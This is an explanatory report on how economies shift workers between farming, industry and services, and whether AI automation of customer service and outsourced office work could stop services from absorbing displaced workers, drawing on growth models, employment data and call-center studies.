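# Where displaced workers go if AI automates the service sectors that usually absorb them

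## How workers move between sectors, and the question AI raises

Structural transformation is the movement of workers and output between agriculture, manufacturing and services as an economy grows. The economist Simon Kuznets documented it in the 1950s and 1960s, and the broad pattern has held up well since. Farming shrinks, industry grows for a while and then shrinks, and services keep growing. Economists usually track the process through employment shares, the fraction of all workers employed in each sector. These shares can change without anyone switching jobs, as when farmers retire and their children go to work in shops.

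Workers began moving out of farming at very different times in different countries. In Britain, farming already employed less than 30% of workers by the mid-nineteenth century, and less than 6% by the 1960s (Amodio, Poschke and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Development*). In 1960, South Korea and Brazil still had around 60% of their workers on farms, and India around 70%. But these countries had similar shares of workers in farming when they reached similar levels of income per person. The exception to this pattern is the share of workers in industry, which has followed a different path in countries that started late than in those that started early.

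### Three historical patterns

In *Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper on how the technology could affect growth and jobs, Liu (2024) sorts countries by income and finds three paths.

In rich countries, workers moved from farms to factories and then to offices and shops. Manufacturing's share of employment peaked at around 30%, and farming's was below 3% by 2010. Most of this shift happened before trade and offshoring took off in the 1990s, by which time these countries were already service economies.

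In upper-middle-income countries, the manufacturing share peaked lower than in rich countries, at around 20%, and at a lower level of income. Economists call this pattern premature deindustrialization. Services then became the largest employer, but most of these jobs were not in the well-paid office services that had grown in rich countries.

Most poorer countries hardly had a factory stage. Manufacturing's share stayed low and flat, and in most of these countries more than half of workers were still in farming in 2010. Those who left farming went straight into retail, restaurants, hotels and personal services. *Skipping the Factory* (Peters, Zhang and Zilibotti, 2026) treats this as a separate growth path, built on consumer services that people can buy only where they live.

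Published figures for these peaks differ, mainly because many datasets report "industry", which adds construction, mining and utilities to manufacturing. Amodio and colleagues use this wider measure and put the peak at 40–50% of employment in the United States and Western Europe, about 30% in Mexico and India, and under 25% in Bangladesh, Ghana and Thailand. These levels are higher than those for manufacturing alone, but the ordering of countries is the same.

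*Inclusive Service Sector-Led Growth (ISSG)* (Shaffer, 2024) gives more recent numbers, using estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency. The table shows the percentage of workers in each sector in 2000 and 2018, with every country counting equally.

| Country income group | Agriculture | Industry | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.9 → 3.8 | 26.1 → 22.8 | 67.0 → 73.4 |
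| Upper-middle | 26.6 → 19.1 | 21.9 → 21.7 | 51.5 → 59.2 |
| Lower-middle | 46.9 → 34.5 | 15.1 → 18.8 | 37.9 → 46.8 |
| Low | 66.6 → 55.0 | 8.9 → 10.9 | 24.5 → 34.1 |

In the low-income group, farming's share of employment fell by 11.6 percentage points, while services' share rose by 9.6. Services were the main absorbing sector, economists' term for a sector that takes in workers who leave other sectors or never get hired there.

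Because each country counts once, the table understates what happened in the two largest. In India between 2000 and 2018, industry's share rose by 9.1 points and services' by 9.3. Some of the new industrial jobs may have been in construction, which counts as industry, and Amodio and colleagues describe India as a country that may be skipping manufacturing altogether. Shaffer also finds wide variation within every income group, and a fair number of countries where industry added at least as many workers as services, so the third pattern is a tendency with many exceptions.

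Passing through factory work on the way matters because manufacturing had an unusual combination of features. It gave stable, fairly productive jobs to people with little schooling, it could sell to the whole world, and latecomers could copy its technology. Liu argues that low-paid services lack most of this: they offer little chance to learn, sell little abroad and gain little from scale. Amodio and colleagues are less pessimistic, citing newer research in which some services, including logistics and finance, have several of the features that once distinguished manufacturing. Which view is more accurate depends a good deal on the services in question.

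### What counts as a service

Statisticians classify an activity as a service if it is not farming, resource extraction or manufacturing, so the category includes both street vending and surgery. By Liu's figures, services account for over 60% of the world's employment. In the United States and China in 2022, the industry with the highest average earnings (information and communication technology) and the one with the lowest (hotels and restaurants) were both services. If we know only that displaced workers moved into services, we know very little about how they are doing.

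A more useful division is by where the customer can be. Firms can sell tradable services, such as call handling and software, to customers in other countries. People use local services, such as haircuts, meals and bus rides, where they are produced. Tradable services can outgrow the home market, and poorer countries have built an export industry on them through business process outsourcing (BPO), in which a company hires an outside firm, often abroad, to run its call centers and back-office work. Demand for local services depends on what people nearby have to spend. The division also matters for AI, because work that a company can send abroad electronically is often work it could give to software instead, while local services like haircuts must be done in person.

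Liu divides sectors slightly differently. The "high-skill" group consists of information and communication services, finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services, which are all well paid, heavily digital and tradable. Everything else is "low-skill", including hospitals and schools, which have many highly educated staff but trade little and use less digital technology. The label is shorthand and doesn't fit some workers in the group, such as surgeons. The grouping also doesn't fully match the distinction between tradable and local services, because administrative support, which usually includes call centers, is in the low-skill group even though it is one of the more heavily traded services.

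Most service workers in developing countries work outside the tradable, well-paid services. Shaffer breaks down service employment in low- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In 2018 the largest branch was trade, which here means shops, wholesalers, vehicle repair, hotels and restaurants. It employed 18.1% of all workers and accounted for nearly half of the growth in service employment since 2000. Business services, finance and real estate together employed 5.6%. They were growing much faster, from a small base, and accounted for over 40% of new service employment in upper-middle-income countries but only about 8% in low-income countries.

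In *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, Rodrik (2026), a development economist at Harvard, complains that discussion of services and growth tends to concentrate on that small, fast-growing part, which he thinks is a poor fit for low-income settings. In Social Europe's *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, he roughly calculates that about 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers are in occupations that neither need a university education nor face international competition: subsistence farmers, street vendors, shop and restaurant staff, and casual laborers. In projections that leave out China, the IMF's *Rethinking Development* (2026) similarly puts about two-thirds of the developing world's labor force in non-tradable jobs that need no college degree.

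### When a sector absorbs workers

Much of this work is informal, meaning it is outside labor law, payroll tax and social insurance. Informal workers have no enforceable contract, no sick pay and no pension. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8% of the world's workers were informal in 2024, and UN News (2026) puts the figure for sub-Saharan Africa at nearly nine in ten.

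Informal work often comes with underemployment, in which a job offers too few hours, pays too little or underuses the worker's skills. Statisticians measure the shortage of hours most precisely. Under the 2013 standard of the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS), people are in time-related underemployment if they have a job, work fewer hours than a set threshold, want more hours and are available to work them. The standard also recommends looking separately at people whose jobs waste their skills or pay them too little, but these problems are harder to measure and fewer countries publish figures on them.

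So it is too quick to say that a sector "absorbed" displaced workers because they turned up in it. Three tests are worth keeping apart:

- **Existence.** Are there jobs at all?
- **Pay.** Do the jobs pay about as well as the ones that people lost, or would otherwise have had?
- **Pace.** Do jobs of that quality open about as fast as the old ones close?

Suppose an insurance company in a lower-middle-income country automates its claims processing with AI and lays off a clerk. She has no unemployment benefit and her family cannot support her for long, so within two weeks she is selling snacks outside a bus station. In the national labor survey, anyone who did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the past week counts as employed, and so she does too. The unemployment rate does not change, and the existence test is met.

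The move fails on pay. She earns a fraction of her old salary, no longer pays into a pension, and doesn't use her knowledge of insurance. It also fails on pace, though less obviously, because she opened the stall almost at once. Employers may take years to create another job like the one she lost. Meanwhile, if other insurers lay off their clerks around the same time, more stalls outside the bus station will compete for the same number of commuters, and each vendor will earn less.

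Unemployment usually rises little when workers lose their jobs in countries without a safety net. Instead, according to the ILO's *Development of an indicator of labour underutilisation*, "the excess supply of labour gets absorbed through a decrease in earnings". Most people who cannot find or create any work stop looking, so they are not counted as unemployed either. eTrade for all reports an ILO projection of only 4.9% global unemployment in 2026, alongside nearly 300 million workers who live on less than three dollars a day. In a rich country, a displaced clerk could draw benefits and hold out for a better job, so the same shock would be more likely to show up as unemployment.

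A labor market can also fail all three tests for reasons unrelated to AI. The Center for Global Development estimates that nearly a quarter of young Africans will struggle to find work, and it blames labor markets that were never built to absorb them. This problem predates language models by decades. Evidence that AI is displacing people therefore has to show a change from what was already happening.

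### The worry as an argument

Workers have long faced displacement, the loss of a job or task to a machine, a rival or a change in demand. Reallocation, the movement of displaced workers or new entrants into other jobs, is not new either. The worry about AI is that displacement will continue and reallocation will stall. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. If a machine can substitute for labor in general, it can also do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

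Amodei had softened this view by May. In an earlier Fortune (2026) article, he cited the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law. The Jevons paradox is the nineteenth-century observation that using something more efficiently can increase total demand for it, which suggests that cheaper work leads to more work. Amdahl's law is a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole, which suggests that whatever humans still have to do becomes the bottleneck and so stays valuable. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did, so the pace test remains unresolved even if one accepts everything else.

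Spelled out for the service sectors, the worry has four steps:

1. Services absorbed labor because demand for them grew faster than their productivity.
2. AI now does the work of several large absorbing services.
3. No other sector can take the displaced workers at comparable pay and in time.
4. So growth paths and political stability are at risk.

The sections below test each step against the evidence. What each one claims needs some care first.

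The first claim is close to arithmetic. If people want 3% more of a service each year and each worker produces 1% more, employment in that service grows by about 2% a year. If demand grows by 1% and output per worker by 3%, employment shrinks by about 2%. Slow productivity growth also makes services more expensive relative to goods, an effect called cost disease. The historical claim is that demand for services grew faster than productivity for a very long time, and the argument holds only if AI could reverse that.

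The second claim, about customer service, logistics and advice, concerns task automation, in which machines take over tasks that people did. This differs from giving people tools that make them better at the same tasks, and from exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect. Liu's index of exposure by industry ranks finance and insurance highest, above 0.5, followed by company management, information and communication services, and professional services. The index uses occupation scores from 2023, so it reflects what people expected of AI then. Even an up-to-date score would not show whether a job will be lost, because a highly exposed worker might be replaced or might get through more cases in a day.

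Most of the disagreement is over the third step, which includes the tests of pay and pace. The standard reply is that new kinds of work have always appeared. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But that figure covers 78 years and doesn't show how long workers waited for new jobs or what they earned in the meantime.

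The last step needs two further claims. The first, about growth, is that the jobs AI takes are the ones poorer countries were counting on to get richer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares such countries to young workers who never get a first job and so never get a second. Liu calls a related outcome premature de-professionalization, in which employment in high-skill services peaks earlier, and at a lower income, than it would have without AI. The second claim, about politics, is that people who lose good jobs, or who trained for jobs that never appear, will turn against the governments and institutions they hold responsible. Growth could slow without this backlash in a country where nobody's expectations were high, and a rich country could face the backlash even though it has already developed.

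## Why services have taken in workers

As the arithmetic above showed, employment in a sector grows when demand for its output outpaces output per worker. For the sector's share of all workers, the growth of the workforce has to come off as well:

growth in employment share ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker − growth in the total workforce

If the workforce grows by 1% a year, demand for a sector's output has to grow more than 1 percentage point faster than its productivity for the sector's share of workers to rise. This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any sector at any time.

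One explanation for why services gained workers for so long is that their productivity grew slowly. Another is that people spend a larger part of their income on services as they get richer. The difference matters because AI could both end the slow productivity growth and raise incomes.

### Slow productivity growth

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) distinguishes activities where labor is a means to an end from activities where the labor is more or less the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how much labor went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing it. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences don't want it performed in less. Teaching is a milder case, since people worry when classes get too large.

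Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year in factories and not at all in services, while employers in both pay the same wage, which rises with factory productivity. The cost of each unit stays the same in factories because output per hour rises as fast as wages. In services, the cost of each unit rises by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. This effect is called cost disease, and it happens even if every service firm is well run.

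When services become more expensive relative to goods, the effect on workers depends on how buyers respond. If buyers keep spending the same share of their money on services, they buy fewer services relative to goods, and the share of workers in each sector doesn't change. If they keep buying goods and services in the same ratio despite the change in prices, workers have to keep moving into services until almost everyone works there. This requires that demand for services respond little to price or strongly to income, or that a government subsidize them. Some services met none of these conditions. Baumol's extreme example is the large stately house, which took so much labor to run that even wealthy buyers lost interest.

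When the ratio does hold and the workforce is constant, the economy's growth rate in Baumol's model equals factory productivity growth multiplied by the share of workers still in factories. If factory productivity grows by 2% a year, the economy grows by 1% when half of workers are in factories and by 0.4% when a fifth are.

Cost disease, which economists usually discuss as a problem for growth and public budgets, helped people leaving farms and factories find work, because each extra lesson or haircut needed about as much labor as the one before. It also supported their pay. A teacher in Baumol's model gets a raise every year without teaching more pupils, because the school has to match what factories offer. This requires other employers to have rising productivity and still want workers, and AI might stop both from being true at once.

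Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, extended the argument to any number of sectors. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when relative prices change. For any two sectors that produce only for consumers, Ngai and Pissarides show that:

growth of employment in A relative to B = (1 − σ) × (productivity growth in B − productivity growth in A)

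Suppose productivity grows 2 percentage points a year faster in factories making consumer goods than in services. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between goods and services, is 0.5, service employment grows by 1% a year relative to factory employment. If σ is 1, the split of workers doesn't change, and if σ is above 1, workers move towards the factories. So slower productivity growth draws workers into services only if goods and services are complements, meaning that σ is below 1.

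Ngai and Pissarides also disagree with Baumol's prediction that growth will fade. Their model includes capital. The part of manufacturing that makes machines keeps a constant share of workers, while employment in consumer industries shifts towards the sector where productivity grows most slowly. The economy as a whole can then keep growing steadily.

### Rising incomes

As households get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food. Ngai and Pissarides's model leaves this out, because a household in it whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) therefore presents a model in which demand shifts with income as well as prices, and the effect of income persists as countries get rich.

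Comin and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between farming, manufacturing and services, using an average of 42 years of data from each of 39 countries since the Second World War. Their main estimate is 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.69, so the three are complements. They also estimated income elasticities, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by one percent. For the average country and year, these are 0.56 for farm products, 1.03 for manufactures and 1.14 for services.

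They then divided the employment shifts that the model predicts within countries into an income effect and a price effect. Income accounts for 98% of the predicted shift between farming and manufacturing. It accounts for at least 73% of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services, even if all of the overlap between the two effects is attributed to prices. The model leaves much unexplained, since its predictions have only 57% as much variance as the actual ratio of service to manufacturing employment. But on these estimates, slow productivity growth was a smaller reason than rising income for services taking in workers.

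This is encouraging because it suggests that services could become more productive and still strongly attract workers. But the price effect was small in a period when productivity in different sectors diverged slowly. A sudden jump in service productivity would change relative prices much more, which would make the price effect larger.

Rising incomes also shift spending toward services less strongly as countries get richer. For the year 2000, Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity of services at 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands. If incomes doubled while prices and these elasticities stayed constant, spending on services would rise to about 2.4 times its original level in Tanzania and 2.06 times in the Netherlands, so the share of Dutch spending that goes to services would hardly change. Income elasticities have to average 1 across a household's spending, so once services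 take up most of the budget, their elasticity can't be far above 1.

The Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) notes that industrial companies outsourced work they used to do themselves, so part of the historical shift also had little to do with what households wanted. When a car maker replaces its own accountants with an outside firm, statisticians record fewer manufacturing workers and more service workers, even if the same people do the same job.

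### How one advance can fill or empty a sector

A small example shows how much depends on σ. An economy has 100 workers, half in sector A and half in sector B. Labor is the only input, everyone earns the same wage, and income has no separate effect on what people choose. A new tool then lets each worker in A produce X times as much, and nothing changes in B.

1. Each unit of A takes 1/X as much labor as before, so its price relative to B falls to 1/X.
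2. Buyers respond by increasing their purchases of A relative to B by a factor of X^σ.
3. Employment in A relative to B therefore changes by a factor of X^σ ÷ X, or X^(σ−1).

Suppose productivity in A quadruples. If σ is 0.5, relative employment in A halves, leaving 33 workers in A and 67 in B. If σ is 2, relative employment in A quadruples, giving 80 workers in A and 20 in B. If σ is 1, nobody moves. The three cases differ only in how much more of A people buy when it gets cheaper.

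Payroll processing is probably close to the first case. A company with 200 employees needs 200 payslips a month and won't order more if the price falls. Legal advice may be closer to the second, since many people with a dispute or a lease to check go without a lawyer because of the cost. The same software could then reduce the number of payroll clerks and increase the number of people giving legal advice. The growth in legal work might not last, because once everyone who wants a lease checked can afford it, further price cuts bring in few new customers and σ falls.

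The effect of automation on employment also depends on whether one looks at a single firm or the whole industry. A call center that gets a better tool before its rivals can cut its prices, take their customers and hire more staff. But demand across the industry may hardly grow, because people don't have more complaints when complaints are cheaper to handle. Hiring by early adopters therefore doesn't show that the industry as a whole will add jobs.

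The example assumes that everyone who leaves A starts work in B at once and for the same wage. So it can show which way workers would move, but not how long they would wait for new jobs or whether those jobs would pay as well as the old ones.

### When only some services speed up

So far this section has treated services as a single sector, but AI is unlikely to affect hotels and insurers equally. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024) split services in two and asked whether the part with slower productivity growth would eventually take over the economy, as Baumol feared.

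Duernecker and colleagues used American data from 1947 to 2019 to class service industries as "progressive" if their productivity grew faster than the services average and "stagnant" if it grew more slowly. They measured productivity as value added (output minus purchased inputs) per hour of work, adjusted for workers' skills. It grew by 2.35% a year in progressive services, 2.05% in goods and 0.33% in stagnant services.

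| Progressive services | Growth per year | Stagnant services | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications and broadcasting | 4.74% | Computer systems design | 0.83% |
| Administrative and support services | 2.35% | Outpatient health care | 0.69% |
| Retail | 2.12% | Education | 0.65% |
| Trucking | 1.98% | Legal services | 0.37% |
| Insurance | 1.63% | Hospitals and residential care | 0.11% |
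| Warehousing | 1.32% | Restaurants and bars | −0.50% |

Much of the customer service and logistics work that AI could take over is in the left-hand columns. Productivity in these industries was already growing fairly fast before generative AI, so they were never the clearest examples of Baumol's mechanism. Advisory work is more divided, with insurance on one side and law on the other.

The table also counts against Baumol's view that an activity's technology largely determines which group it belongs to. He treated retail as a service with roughly constant productivity and expected self-service and supermarkets to bring only temporary gains, but over the following decades retail productivity kept pace with that of goods. Duernecker and colleagues examined 37 service industries and found that 15 changed groups between the first and second halves of the period, 11 of them from progressive to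 stagnant. Some of the figures for stagnant services are also probably too low, because statisticians struggle to measure improvements in quality.

Duernecker and colleagues chose the values of σ that best matched the American data. They put σ at 0.27 between goods and services, which makes them strong complements, and at 1.029 between progressive and stagnant services, which makes them just barely substitutes. A version with σ set to exactly 1 and no income effect within services fits almost as well, but they prefer 1.029 because household spending data also suggest a value above 1. They also find that demand for stagnant services rises more with income than demand for progressive services does.

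If productivity in each sector keeps growing at its average rate for 1999–2019, overall productivity growth is projected to slip only slightly, from 0.81% a year in 2019–2039 to 0.74% in 2069–2089. If stagnant services have no productivity growth, it would slip from 0.73% to 0.65%. The slowdown is mild because goods have little further to shrink, having already fallen from 45% of the economy's value added in 1947 to 20% in 2019, and because the balance within services hardly changes. Stagnant services made up 59% of service value added in 1947 and are projected to make up 60% in 2089.

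Under the two-sector formula, if AI quadruples productivity in half of services and σ is 1.029, as estimated, that half's share of service workers rises from 50% to 51%. Lower prices raise demand almost exactly enough to keep the same number of people employed there. On this evidence, a large productivity gain in customer service or logistics would not by itself push many workers into hospitals and restaurants.

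The result is very different if AI speeds up all services at once. Services then become cheaper relative to goods, and σ between the two is only 0.27. If 80% of workers start in services and productivity quadruples in all of them, the formula gives a service share of 59%. Higher incomes would offset part of this fall, but many people would still have to find work making goods, in factories that may also be automating.

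The figure of 1.029 describes how American buyers traded off two very broad groups of services before generative AI, so it is a poor guide to any particular pair, such as call handling and nursing. Duernecker and colleagues also tried a version with six service branches, and its elasticity parameters were all at or below 1. Those parameters don't translate directly into a σ for each pair, but they give little support to the idea that services in general are easy to substitute. The pattern may also be partly American. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) found that certain stagnant services expanded strongly in Europe, and they expect a larger drag on productivity growth there than in the United States.

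### When machines replace the workers

All of these models treat a technical advance as raising each worker's output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo start from tasks instead, and separate three effects of automation on the demand for labor. The displacement effect is the work people lose when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the demand for labor that lower costs add, both in the tasks people still do and in other industries where customers spend what they save. The reinstatement effect is the demand for labor created by new tasks that people do better than machines.

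The two-sector example can show how displacement changes the result. Suppose each unit of service A takes four hours of labor, and software then does the work of three of those hours. If the software is free, the labor and price per unit fall to a quarter, and the outcome is the same as if workers had become four times as productive. If the software instead costs as much per unit as one hour of labor, the price falls only by half, but the labor per unit still falls to a quarter. The table shows the percentage of workers who end up in sector A, assuming making the software takes almost no labor.

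| What happens in sector A | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each worker produces four times as much | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Software does three of every four hours, for the price of one | 26% | 33% | 50% |
| Software does everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, all of the sector's revenue goes to wages, so the sector has to hire when its revenue grows. In the third row, half goes to the owners of the software, so with σ at 2, A employs no more people even though customers spend twice as much on A relative to B as before.

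Software that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces is worse for them than much cheaper software. If it costs as much as 2.9 hours of labor, the price of A falls by only 2.5%, so hardly any new customers arrive, and employment in A drops to 21% even when σ is 2.

In the last row, σ no longer matters. When σ is 2 and productivity rises without limit, the original formula puts almost every worker in sector A. But if productivity rises because the workers are removed, sector A employs no one, however much of the service people buy. The two-sector example therefore works only while producing the service requires people.

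This makes it hard to tell from statistics which kind of change is under way. Output per hour of human work quadruples in both the second and third rows. The rows differ in how far prices fall and how much of the revenue still goes to wages, so a report that AI has doubled output per worker in some office isn't enough to show which kind of change is happening there.

The table leaves out reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers. These might include checking the software's work or dealing with customers it can't help, and if there were enough of them, employment in A could recover. But the new tasks may not appear, or machines may become able to do them too. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026) reviews earlier research that found mixed effects from past automation. Robots reduced employment and wages in some local labor markets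 in the United States, while in Germany growth in service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced.

### Effects through supply chains

Both companies and households buy services. According to the Bundesbank, a group of services that includes IT and professional work accounted for about 33% of all intermediate inputs used in the United States in 2020, up 20 percentage points since 1970. If software gets cheaper, a bank may use more of it and employ fewer clerks, pass some of the saving on to its customers, and buy less from its other suppliers. These changes can affect workers in industries that have never bought the software.

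Dueñas and Mandel simulate this with a model of 163 industries in each of 49 countries and regions, based on trade and production data for 2022. Productivity in digital industries, such as computing, telecommunications and electronics, rises by 35% over ten years and stays the same everywhere else. Prices and purchases then adjust gradually, and workers slowly move to industries that pay more. They move more easily between industries that buy similar inputs, since this similarity is used as a rough measure of whether their skills will transfer.

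The simulation has two versions. In the first, companies buy digital products like any other supply. In the second, 49 industries with high exposure to digital technology can use these products more directly in place of labor and capital, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.80 instead of 0.33. Output and GDP rise in both versions in every economy Dueñas and Mandel report on, with GDP gains of about 3% in the European Union and close to 6% in China. Most of the effects are larger in the second version.

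Workers move into digital industries, and in Germany, the United States and South Korea many of them come from services. This reverses the usual historical pattern, in which services took in workers from elsewhere. But services generally lose less than 1% of their working hours, and an industry can become far more important to the economy without needing many more people. In the version with closer substitution, digital output roughly doubles in China and South Korea, but the increases in digital working hours that Dueñas and Mandel highlight, in Japan, Brazil, Italy and France, are only about 8–10% for some skill groups.

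Pay changes more than working hours do. Total pay, before adjusting for prices, rises by roughly 5–14% in digital industries and falls in most others, often by a larger percentage than hours. Lower consumer prices offset some of the fall, but the model doesn't show whether particular groups of workers end up better off.

Dueñas and Mandel also estimate how many working hours would still need to move between industries for similarly skilled workers to earn the same in each. In Germany, this is about 1.0–1.3% of working hours, depending on skill, if nobody can change industry. Even when workers move quickly, about half of the gap remains when the simulation ends, five years after the productivity gains stop.

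The model probably understates what AI could do to employment. It holds the total supply of labor fixed and spreads all of it across industries, so it can't produce unemployment. It also leaves out the automation and creation of individual tasks. The 35% gain it assumes over a decade is only about 3% a year. Its estimates are best read as the movement of workers between industries that cheaper digital products could cause even if AI never fully replaced anyone.

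## Customer service and outsourced office work

Customer service is the easiest place to test the claim that AI now does the work of the large service sectors that usually absorb displaced workers. Call-center agents deal with customers by phone or text chat, so they do the whole job through a computer. Companies also record many of these conversations, which gives AI developers plenty of training examples.

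*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies one such operation, which provides technical support for a large American company that sells office software to small businesses. Most of its agents work in the Philippines. A typical chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time diagnosing the problem. Half of the chats are about payroll, taxes or account access, and 16 topics cover over 90% of all chats. Managers estimate that 20–40% of an agent's take-home pay comes from bonuses for measures such as speed and the share of problems solved. Outsourcing companies often also do office work that customers never see, such as accounts and medical records.

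People can get these jobs without much experience, which makes them valuable in poorer countries. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), Yoni Epstein, who runs the outsourcing company itel, says the will to work matters most because each company can teach the skills. Von Maltitz, who heads a company that sells call-center technology in South Africa, says in *AI could reduce call centre job churn* (2026) that the country's call centers draw on a growing pool of young, first-time workers. An ILO working paper, cited in Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), finds that the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but a disproportionate number of them are the entry-level office jobs that have led women and young people into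 lasting, decent work.

Foreign companies create these jobs because wages are low by their standards. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, puts monthly pay for Filipino call-center workers at about $243 to $1,948, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

### What AI handles and what it passes on

A customer who can't log in usually has one of a few common problems. Solving it mostly means recognizing the pattern and suggesting what worked before, which language models do well. Companies are therefore moving simple, repetitive requests to self-service, where customers deal only with software, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. AI also looks up information and summarizes calls for the remaining agents.

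Other contacts still go to people, for reasons that have little to do with the model's capabilities. According to the consultancy Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, many centers won't be ready to automate work that involves regulatory, safety or financial liability, because mistakes cost too much. Others haven't written down the knowledge the software would need, or haven't connected it to their back-office systems. A chatbot with no access to the billing system can explain the refund policy but can't issue a refund. Companies can build these connections with time and money, but liability may keep some work with people for longer.

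Estimates of what AI could do are much higher than this. Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks have high automation potential, which is a measure of exposure rather than job losses. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads".

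### What happened when agents got an AI assistant

The company in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study gave its agents an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents during chats. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. Agents on the same team started in different months, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare how each agent's performance changed after getting the tool with how it changed over the same period for agents who didn't have it. Their data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant.

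With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of about 2. They finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once. The estimate rises to 24% without an adjustment for differences between individual agents, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already faster than those who never did.

Beginners and weaker agents gained most. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and did slightly worse on quality. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with over six months' experience who did not. The developers had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when training the model, so the assistant was probably passing those agents' habits on to newcomers. Agents seem to have retained some of what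 they learned. When the assistant broke down, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy.

The study's 2023 working paper covers 5,179 agents and reports gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. The later version reports a 30% gain for less skilled and less experienced agents.

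*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports similar results from a newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Agents were given access to an AI assistant at random, so managers' choices about who got it can't explain the results. Agents with the tool responded faster and got higher ratings, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. Ratings improved most for the agents who had the lowest ratings beforehand.

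### Why faster agents don't settle how many a company hires

Suppose a call center has 1,000 agents and a tool lets each of them resolve 15% more problems per hour. If the number of problems stays the same, the center needs about 870 agents. If customers bring 15% more problems, it still needs 1,000, and if they bring 30% more, it has to hire more agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on total hiring or wages. They warn that companies could respond either by hiring more beginners or by looking for systems that replace agents altogether.

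The center needs far fewer agents once software resolves some contacts alone. If the software handles 40% of contacts and the remaining agents are 15% faster, the center needs about 520 agents, or somewhat more if the contacts left for them are harder than average. Contacts would have to nearly double to keep all 1,000 agents busy, assuming the software handles no more than 40% of the new ones.

So a lot depends on how much customer contact would grow if it were cheaper. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, expects it to grow a great deal, arguing in Rogelberg's article that cheaper contacts mean "more customers served, more channels opened and more markets worth reaching". A forum post, *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, takes the opposite view: "There really is a lump of calls to answer". The post estimates that human agents charge $2–10 per call, while AI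 agents will cost pennies.

The second view seems closer to the truth for ordinary complaints, because they don't multiply when they get cheaper to handle. There is some unmet demand, since customers who hang up after half an hour on hold still have a problem. Companies might also offer help at hours or in languages that they couldn't afford before. But many of these extra contacts would be simple enough to go straight to software.

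A center can also shrink without laying anyone off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of agents leave each year. At that rate, a center with 1,000 agents has to hire 600 a year to stay the same size. If it hires only 470, it ends the year with 870 agents. That cuts jobs by 13% and hiring by 22%, and the loss falls on people who would have been hired. The assistant in the study also made newer agents less likely to quit, which leaves fewer openings for others.

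### The employment figures

The two main sources on call-center employment seem to contradict each other. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, finds that the number of call-center workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and the most recent fall was the steepest. There were no year-over-year falls in the company's 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

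The Philippine outsourcing industry is growing, according to figures from its association, IBPAP (2026). It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Daily Tribune's *IT-BPM sector posts strong growth in 2025, eyes nearly 2M jobs* (2026) gives the association's year-end estimate of about 80,000 new jobs.

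| Source | Workers counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-center workers worldwide | December 2023 to about mid-2026 | Down 5.3% |
| Daily Tribune, from the industry association | All Philippine outsourced IT and office work | 2025 | Up about 80,000, to 1.9 million |
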